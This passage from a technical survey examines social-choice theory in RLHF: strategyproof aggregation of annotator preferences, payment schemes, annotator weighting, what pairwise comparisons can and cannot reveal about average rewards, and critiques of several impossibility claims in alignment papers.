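Under random dictatorship, a source gains nothing by lying. Its report matters only when the rule draws that source, and then an honest report gives it its favourite response. In 1977 Gibbard extended his theorem to rules that use chance. If such a rule depends only on rankings and is strategyproof, it must be a lottery over simple rules of two kinds: those in which one source's ranking decides, and those that only ever choose between two fixed responses. If there are at least three responses and the rule must also pick any response that every source ranks first, it must be random dictatorship.

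### One strategic source among k

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training on comparisons. Each of k sources judges n fixed pairs of responses, with Bradley–Terry noise. Each source's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response. A strategic source answers as if it had different weights, to get a policy it prefers. The developer wants the policy with the highest average true reward.

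They show that a single source can eliminate almost all of the achievable reward under the cautious method of Zhong and colleagues, which estimates each source's reward and maximises welfare under the least favourable estimates. Suppose 99 sources score response a at 0.01 and b at 0, while the hundredth scores a at 0 and b at barely more than 0. Response b also has a feature that nobody cares about, such as rhyme. The hundredth source answers as if it loved rhyme, so its estimated score for b is 1, the highest the method allows. The estimated total is then 1 for b and 0.99 for a, so the policy writes b, whose true total is barely more than 0.

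The attack works because the honest sources have only mild preferences. If they also had scores near 1, one liar could not outweigh them. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that the loss can approach the largest possible reward, but that figure applies to the sum of the sources' rewards. The loss in average reward is k times smaller.

They also prove that, in the worst case, every strategyproof rule loses at least (k − 1)/k of the achievable reward, where k is the number of sources. That is 75 per cent with four sources and 99 per cent with a hundred. Suppose each source gives a reward of 1 to a different favourite response, 0.99 to a second choice that all the sources share, and close to 0 to everything else. Always selecting the shared choice gives an average reward of 0.99. A dictatorship, fixed or random, selects one source's favourite and gives an average of about 1/k. A rule that considers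 only two fixed responses does no better if the shared choice is not one of them.

Random dictatorship never does worse than this if no score is negative, because it picks each source's favourite with probability 1/k. In the running example, it loses only 3 per cent.

The proof is firmer for policies that always write one response than for policies that randomise. Gibbard's 1977 theorem concerns rules under which a source does best by reporting honestly, for every set of scores that fits its ranking, but the proof shows this only for scores of the special form above. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that nobody has yet found an explicit description of all strategyproof rules for sources that maximise expected reward.

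### The pessimistic median

To get around the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate each source's feature weights from its comparisons, and draw a confidence region around the estimate.
2. Take the median weight for each feature separately, for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
3. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

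The guarantee requires that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently, so that the attainable feature averages fill a box. The best policy then depends only on whether the median weight for each feature is positive or negative, which amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A source that reports the wrong sign for a feature can only make the outcome worse for itself, and exaggerating a weight without changing its sign has no effect.

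This condition is hard to meet. The possible policies over four responses to one prompt don't form a box, because making one response more likely makes at least one other less likely. That is why source 1 could manipulate the median scores in the running example. Features of text also constrain one another. For example, a shorter response has less room for detail.

The method is only approximately strategyproof even with a box, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. A source can gain at most about κ√(d/n) by lying, up to constants and logarithms, where κ is large if its comparisons provide little information about some of the policies that training might produce. The data must cover every policy that a lie might bring about, whereas results in this field usually require good data only about the best policy.

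If all the sources are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d/k) + C·k·√(d/n),

where C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the price of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as sources are added. The second grows with k, so each source must supply comparisons in proportion to k² just to keep it constant. The same bound holds if sources exaggerate without changing any signs.

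The first term relies on a lemma that the median of many sources' weights approaches their mean. This is false for skewed preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of sources give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it +3. The mean is 0.6, so the best policy promotes the feature, but the median is −1, so the algorithm suppresses it. Adding more sources makes this mistake more certain. The method converges to the best policy only when the median and the mean agree, at least in sign.

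Wojtowicz and colleagues find strategyproof rules in another restricted setting, where a model repeatedly chooses between two responses and rewards are again linear in known features. The sources vote on each pair, and extra support for a response never lowers its probability. Each source does best by voting honestly, because each choice has only two options and a source's rewards add up across choices. Random dictatorship is one such rule, and a single model can reproduce its average effects to any desired accuracy.

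They also prove that a pooled reward model is strategyproof in this setting if annotators answer without noise and the training pairs match those in use. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a response, the model chooses it about 60 per cent of the time, and a false answer only moves that figure away from what the annotator wants. With noisy answers, an annotator who would pick a response 70 per cent of the time gains by always picking it. The result also assumes that the model chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A policy that maximises the fitted reward can still be manipulated, as the Borda row of the table shows.

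Random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable gain over a coin toss between the two responses if a few people care intensely and most care slightly in the other direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people differed more in the strength of their preferences than in the direction.

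### Charging for influence

Payments can make it worthwhile for sources to report their preferences honestly, while still achieving the best total. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members. The company maximises the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

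Without payments, lying usually pays. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group isn't indifferent between all responses and gives even its least favourite some reward, it can always gain by reporting a lower reward for that response. Their remedy follows the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves tradition in auction theory, in which each party pays for the loss that its participation causes the others:

payment of group i = (the best total the others could get without i) − (the others' total under the chosen policy).

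Both totals include the penalty. The next table calculates source 1's payment in the running example, ignoring the penalty and treating each source as a group of one. Without source 1, the other two would choose c and get a total of 1.6.

| Response chosen | Source 1's reward | The others' total | Source 1 pays | Source 1's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| b | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
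| c | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Source 1's net gain is always the total reward of all three sources minus 1.6, and its report can't affect the 1.6. Its net gain is therefore highest when the response with the highest true total, d, is chosen, and an honest report leads to that choice. Falsely reporting a preference for b would now reduce its net gain from 0.05 to 0.

By symmetry, each source pays 0.5. Together they pay 1.5 for a policy worth 1.65 to them, so the payments take up most of the benefit. The company can't simply charge less. Sun and colleagues prove that, under the usual penalties, any other payment rule that makes honest reporting each source's best strategy can change what a source pays only by an amount that doesn't depend on its own report. If no source may ever receive money, the charges above are the lowest possible. Refunds that depend on a source's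 own report would bring back the incentive to lie.

The scheme also needs rewards and money to be measured in the same unit. Sun and colleagues rescale every reward model to the same maximum or the same sum. Using a common maximum amounts to assuming that every member of every group values their favourite response at the same amount of money. A group whose members value theirs at twice that amount would gain by claiming twice as many members.

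Sources can also defeat the scheme by coordinating their reports. Suppose sources 1 and 2 both report that b is worth 1 and everything else 0. Then b wins, and neither pays anything, because b would still tie for the highest total if either one left. They get 0.6 and 1, instead of 0.05 each, and source 3 gets nothing.

One source can achieve the same result by posing as two. Suppose source 1 registers twice, and each identity claims that its favourite, a, is worth 1 and everything else 0. Then a wins and neither identity pays, because a would still tie for first place if either one were removed. If source 1 had claimed two members under a single name, it would have paid 1.0, so the scheme deters groups from inflating their size but not from splitting into several identities. To prevent this, the company would have to verify who is behind each registration, which is easier for hospitals than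 for anonymous users.

Calculating the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group, to find what the other groups would have chosen without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can search only the checkpoints it has already saved, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can make some payments negative. The payment formula works only for objectives that add up the groups' rewards, so it doesn't cover maximin or the Nash product. If the reward models the company uses differ from the groups' reports by up to ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying.

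In experiments with Llama-2-7B, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In a summarization task, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted high-quality ones. Groups that inflated their size or exaggerated their differences from the other group got a model they preferred, but payments made honesty the better choice in every case shown.

### Weighting annotators by accuracy

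Companies normally pay annotators and don't charge them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, that reward truthful answers to subjective questions when nobody can check them. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward instead of money. In each round, annotators state a probability that one response is better than another, and the developer trains on a weighted average of their answers. After deployment, the developer learns which response customers actually preferred and updates each annotator's weight:

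new weight = old weight × (1 − α · average squared error),

where α is a step size. An annotator who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so exaggeration costs influence. Hao and Duan prove that, over T rounds, the developer's total error exceeds that of the best single annotator by an amount that grows only like √T. With a plain average or a median, the excess can grow in proportion to T.

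They also find that annotators can gain by misreporting when the developer takes the median. This seems to contradict Moulin, but his sources want a result close to their ideal, while these annotators each want the developer to use their own report.

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people are more likely to care about the final policy. Such an annotator could gain weight by answering routine prompts accurately, then use that weight when lying about the few that matter to them.

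The method also needs customers' verdicts on the same pairs that the annotators judged, which it treats as the ground truth. It asks annotators for their own preferences but scores them on how well they predict what customers like. If 70 per cent of customers prefer a response, an annotator who honestly gives it a probability of 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.57 and soon loses influence. The proof of truthfulness assumes that annotators expect customers to share their tastes. Annotators who know that customers' tastes differ do better by reporting those tastes instead of their own, so the method suits a product with one target market better than a population whose disagreements the developer wants to respect.

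*Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates users' reliability without checking individual answers. Users compare responses from two models, one known to be better, and those who pick the better model's response more often get more weight. This can catch careless users, but a strategic user could still get high weight by answering honestly wherever they have no stake.

### How often people misreport

The alignment studies show that sources have reasons to lie, but not that they actually do. Sun and colleagues simulated the lies, Hao and Duan used randomly generated annotators, and the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues are purely theoretical. Hao and Duan take their examples of actual behaviour from other fields. Users of rating systems may give a 0 or a 10 to pull an average towards their real opinion, and weather forecasters are known for overstating the chance of rain.

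The incentive to misreport is probably weak for a paid annotator who supplies a few hundred of a million comparisons and may never use the model. It is stronger for a hospital or company department that will rely on the result and is one of only three or four parties.

Laboratory experiments on matching, where people rank options such as school places and a rule assigns those options, give more direct evidence. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) summarises results for human participants. Under the Boston mechanism, where lying can help, many people misreported their preferences but often failed to choose the false ranking that would have helped them most. Most reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, where the people submitting rankings cannot gain by lying. But some misreported even under random serial dictatorship, where participants choose in a random order and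 nobody can gain by lying.

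## What must be learned and communicated as sources multiply

Even honest comparisons leave out much of what a developer needs to know. In the running example, suppose every source scores d at 0.05 instead of 0.55. Each source still ranks d third, so every comparison has the same result, but d's total falls from 1.65, the highest, to 0.15, the lowest. If sources always pick the response they score higher, a developer can't tell the two cases apart, even with complete rankings from millions of sources.

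### What noisy answers reveal

Noisy answers carry some information about how strongly a source prefers one response to another, as we saw with distortion. Suppose a source picks y over y′ with probability σ((r(y) − r(y′))/q), where a larger q means noisier answers. At q = 0.2, source 1 picks b over d 56 per cent of the time if d is worth 0.55, and 94 per cent of the time if d is worth 0.05.

A developer could ask source 1 many times and learn how its reward gaps compare with one another. But comparing them with source 2's gaps requires knowing how noisy each source is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that multiplying the rewards and q by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. A source with strong preferences and erratic answers therefore looks the same as one with mild preferences and steady answers.

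Pooling the sources hides more, because the developer sees only the average of F(gap) over all sources, where F is the link function that turns a reward gap into a probability. If F were a straight line, such as F(t) = 1/2 + t/2 for gaps between −1 and 1, the developer could work out the average reward gap from this. An average of 60 per cent would mean an average gap of 0.2, however the sources differed. But the logistic curve flattens out, so a gap of 8 gives almost the same probability as a gap of 4. Halpern and colleagues explain that under any nonlinear link, two populations can produce the same proportions but have different average rewards.

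Anonymous comparisons don't determine average rewards, so neither standard RLHF nor DPO can reliably find the policy with the highest average reward under a KL penalty. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that if they could, we could work backwards from the policy's probabilities to the average rewards.

### Indifference, noise and lasting disagreement

Annotators may split evenly between two responses for at least three reasons. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that developers can't tell these reasons apart if each anonymous annotator makes one forced choice, but can if they ask the same person twice and let people decline to choose.

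| Reason for the even split | Two people disagree | One person's two answers differ | People decline, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer one response, half the other | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If we record each answer as +1 or −1, the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person's answers differ when asked twice, equals half the variance between people's average answers. This variance measures lasting disagreement. The result assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable preference. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, some noise will be counted as stable preference.

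These measurements need very different amounts of data. Under the bounds of Saravanan and colleagues, about 180 answers on one pair of responses are enough to estimate the share who decline to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The average preference takes about 740 answers, and the variance between people takes about 3,500 repeated questions and 14,000 single ones. A developer could ask this many questions about each pair in a sample, but not about every pair in a large training set.

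### Two comparisons per source, or a choice from three

If responses have known features, answers about one pair can help interpret answers about another. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that a source's reward is θ · φ, where φ lists d features of the response and θ lists the source's weights on them. They also assume that every θ has length 1 and that, for any direction in feature space, the developer can find two responses that differ in that direction.

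One comparison per source is then enough to find the response with the highest average reward. The developer asks about random directions q, recording q when a source prefers the first response and zero otherwise. Over many questions to one source, the components of q perpendicular to θ cancel, so the average record is c·θ, with c close to 1/√(2πd). If each source answers only one question, the average over all sources is still c times their average θ, which determines the average reward of every response.

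This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for pooled comparisons, because it relies on additional assumptions. Every θ has the same length, so one source can't care more than another about everything, and the wide choice of questions reveals the size of reward gaps. In the running example, a response with features halfway between those of b and c would be worth 0.3 to source 1. Source 1 would prefer d to this response if d were worth 0.55, but not if d were worth 0.05.

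One comparison per source still doesn't reveal how unequally a response is rewarded across sources. Suppose half the sources have weights θ and the other half have −θ. Every comparison then splits the sources evenly, whatever θ is. A response with features along θ gets a positive reward from one half and an equal negative reward from the other, while a response with features at right angles to θ gets zero from every source. Both responses have an average reward of zero, and the sources' answers can't be used to tell them apart.

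Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per source identify the whole distribution of weights, because both answers depend on the same weights. One comparison per source already determines the average of any product of an odd number of weights. A product of an even number of weights can be split into two products of odd numbers of weights, and pairs of answers from the same source determine the average of the two multiplied together. A single graded comparison per source, in which the source says whether its preference exceeds a fixed strength, is also enough for almost every choice of that strength.

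The amount of data needed is still large, even though the number of sources grows only polynomially with the number of features and the accuracy required. With 100 features, the averaging method above needs about 31,000 sources to bring the typical error in the average weights down to 0.1. Estimating the products of two weights, which measure inequality, to the same accuracy takes about 10 million sources with two questions each.

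The results for several comparisons per source also extend to Bradley–Terry noise. Chidambaram and colleagues had already studied that case and found that one comparison per annotator can't support more egalitarian rules. An and Du cite that work as a reason to collect ternary feedback.

Asking for the best of three responses helps even without features. Pairwise questions couldn't distinguish the running example from a population split equally between the rankings d, a, b, c; b, c, a, d; and c, a, b, d. But when asked for the best of a, b and d, the sources in the running example choose a two-thirds of the time and never choose d, while the other population chooses each response a third of the time.

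*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for populations whose rewards follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal correlation, meaning whether people who like one response also tend to like another. In a classic example the paper cites, people choose among a blue bus and two red ones, and each pair splits the population evenly. If each person likes the two red buses equally, half the population will choose the blue bus from all three. If tastes for the three buses are unrelated, only a third will.

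With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of average rewards and correlations produce the same pairwise proportions. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-three choices identify both, apart from a common shift and scale. For n responses, the developer needs data on roughly n² triples, up to logarithmic factors, rather than on all of them. However, n counts every response to every prompt, so a language model would need further structure. Without the normality assumption, choices from two responses don't determine choices from three, and choices from three don't determine choices from four.

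### Learning many reward functions at once

A developer who keeps a separate reward function for each source might expect the data to grow in proportion to the number of sources. Shared structure can delay this growth. At a fixed accuracy and with equally informative data, the error bound of Zhong and colleagues for M parties, d features and r shared directions requires each party to supply comparisons in proportion to

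r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/p),

where p is the permitted chance of failure. The next table uses d = 1,000, r = 5 and p = 0.05, and sets the amounts for ten parties to 1.

| Parties | Comparisons per party | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 3.1 |

Going from ten parties to a thousand increases the total data needed by only 20 per cent, because most of it goes into learning the shared directions. Beyond a thousand parties, most of the data goes into learning each party's own position. The paper's lower bound shows that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of comparisons from each party proportional to r, so the total must eventually grow at least as fast as the number of parties.

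The saving depends on the parties sharing this structure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies a looser version, in which items have a few hidden features but each user's score may be any function of them. Less of what the developer learns about one user then applies to the next.

### Small groups

Without shared structure, accuracy for a group depends on how many answers that group supplies. If its share of the annotators is η and there are T answers in total, the error for that group is proportional to 1/√(ηT). The error for a group with 1 per cent of the annotators is therefore ten times the error for the whole population.

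Under Saravanan and colleagues' bound, measuring a group's average preference on one pair to within 0.1 takes about 740 answers from that group. If the developer recruits annotators at random, this means about 1,500 answers in total for a group that makes up half the population, 7,400 for a group of 10 per cent and 74,000 for a group of 1 per cent. A developer who can identify the group in advance can avoid most of this work by recruiting 740 of its members directly, then giving each group its proper weight.

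How much an error in a group's estimated reward matters depends on the rule for combining preferences. If the group is 1 per cent of the population, an error of 0.5 changes the population average by 0.005. Under maximin, the same error can determine which policy is chosen, because it can change which group appears worst off. With a single pooled reward model, even unlimited data would leave an unusual group misrepresented.

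### How much must agents communicate?

So far the developer has collected answers from sources that didn't need to talk to each other. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much N agents, both people and AI systems, must communicate to agree about M objectives. Each objective is a function fⱼ that gives each of D possible states of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents have different information and may start with different beliefs about which states are likely. They exchange messages and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

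In Nayebi's narrow sense, the agents agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected values of fⱼ differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Let the three objectives be the rewards of the three sources in the running example. Once everyone knows that a is worth 1, 0 and 0.6 to the sources, they agree about a but still want different responses. Agents can also agree and be wrong, as when a person and an AI system start with the same mistaken estimate.

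The next table lists Nayebi's main bounds, leaving out constant factors. The prior distance ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

| Type of bound | Protocols it covers | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Any protocol | MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Lower | Protocols that end with beliefs less than half as far apart as the prior distance | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Lower | Protocols that build a common prior in a particular way, with a limit on how much each bit can change beliefs | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
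| Upper | Nayebi's own protocol | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

In Nayebi's protocol, agents announce their expected values along a network that connects them all. Each surprising announcement lets at least one agent rule out some states. After about N²D messages, the agents can find a common prior, a single set of initial beliefs that would explain everyone's current ones. They adopt it and keep announcing their expectations until they agree. The lower bound for the restricted class in the third row matches the first term of the protocol's upper bound when ν is a constant, but no lower bound matches the second term. The N⁷ in the second term comes partly from assuming the worst network, a ring, where messages take longest to reach everyone.

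Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The lower bound supports this only if the number of values is enormous, because the bound grows in proportion to M, the number of objectives. It is a thousand times as large for a thousand objectives as for one, and it grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does.

The N² in the general lower bound is also doubtful. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), obtains it by adding up the communication each pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. Suppose each agent holds a number between 0 and 1 and the objective is their average. If every agent sends its number to a coordinator, which sends back the average, about 2N short messages bring all the agents into close agreement. Some other objective might still need N², but adding up pairs doesn't prove that one does.

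Growth in proportion to MN is easier to defend. If only one agent knows M unrelated numbers, each of the others needs about log(1/ε) bits to learn each number to within ε. No protocol can avoid this growth if every message has a single recipient. If the agent can broadcast to everyone, the factor N disappears.

Nayebi gives agents with limited computing power a protocol in which they estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. For two agents who share a prior and accept a difference of up to half the scale, the upper bound on the number of calculations has about 19 trillion digits. This bound applies to only one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement is hard. Nayebi also proves that, for some beliefs, any protocol of this sampling type needs a number of samples exponential in D, because the agents disagree only about an extremely rare state. This requirement would not apply to a protocol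 that searched directly for rare dangerous states, and Nayebi recommends that safety tests concentrate on such states.

### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in the position paper *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. Their "alignment trilemma" holds that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, resist attacks and changes in conditions, and remain computationally feasible to train. They say that meeting the first two goals for a global population takes a number of operations at least proportional to 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context.

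The paper says it proves this bound but does not derive it, giving only definitions and an informal statement of the trilemma. The stated bound also decreases as n grows, although elsewhere n is the population size and larger populations are supposed to be harder to serve.

The definitions make the claim harder to believe. A policy is ε-representative if the developer's estimate of its average value to the population is within ε of the truth. If values lie between 0 and 1, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate this average to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Estimating it equally well for a million policies at once takes about 88,000 people. Sahoo and colleagues put the requirement at 10 million to 100 million samples. The main difficulty is getting people to report values on a common scale, which comparisons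 don't provide, but this difficulty doesn't grow exponentially with d.

The definition also has little to do with representing diverse values. In the running example, always writing *a* gives the sources an average of 0.533. A developer who knows this figure has a perfectly representative policy by the paper's definition, even though source 2 gets nothing.

Robustness means that the policy's average value stays above a chosen minimum with probability at least 1 − δ when conditions change at random. A developer can test this by sampling too. If a policy passes about 3,000 randomly drawn tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. Sahoo and colleagues' definition doesn't require the policy to survive an opponent who searches for the worst case. That is a harder problem, and they note that finding the worst case is NP-hard in general. Finding a policy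 that passes both tests may also be hard, though the paper doesn't prove that it is.

The paper's description of current practice is more useful than the impossibility claim. According to the paper, developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from people with similar backgrounds, partly because similar people agree more often and so give cleaner data. Collecting more answers from the same people would not correct the bias from using similar people. Recruiting a wider range of annotators would cost more and produce more disagreement, but the paper does not show that the cost must grow exponentially.
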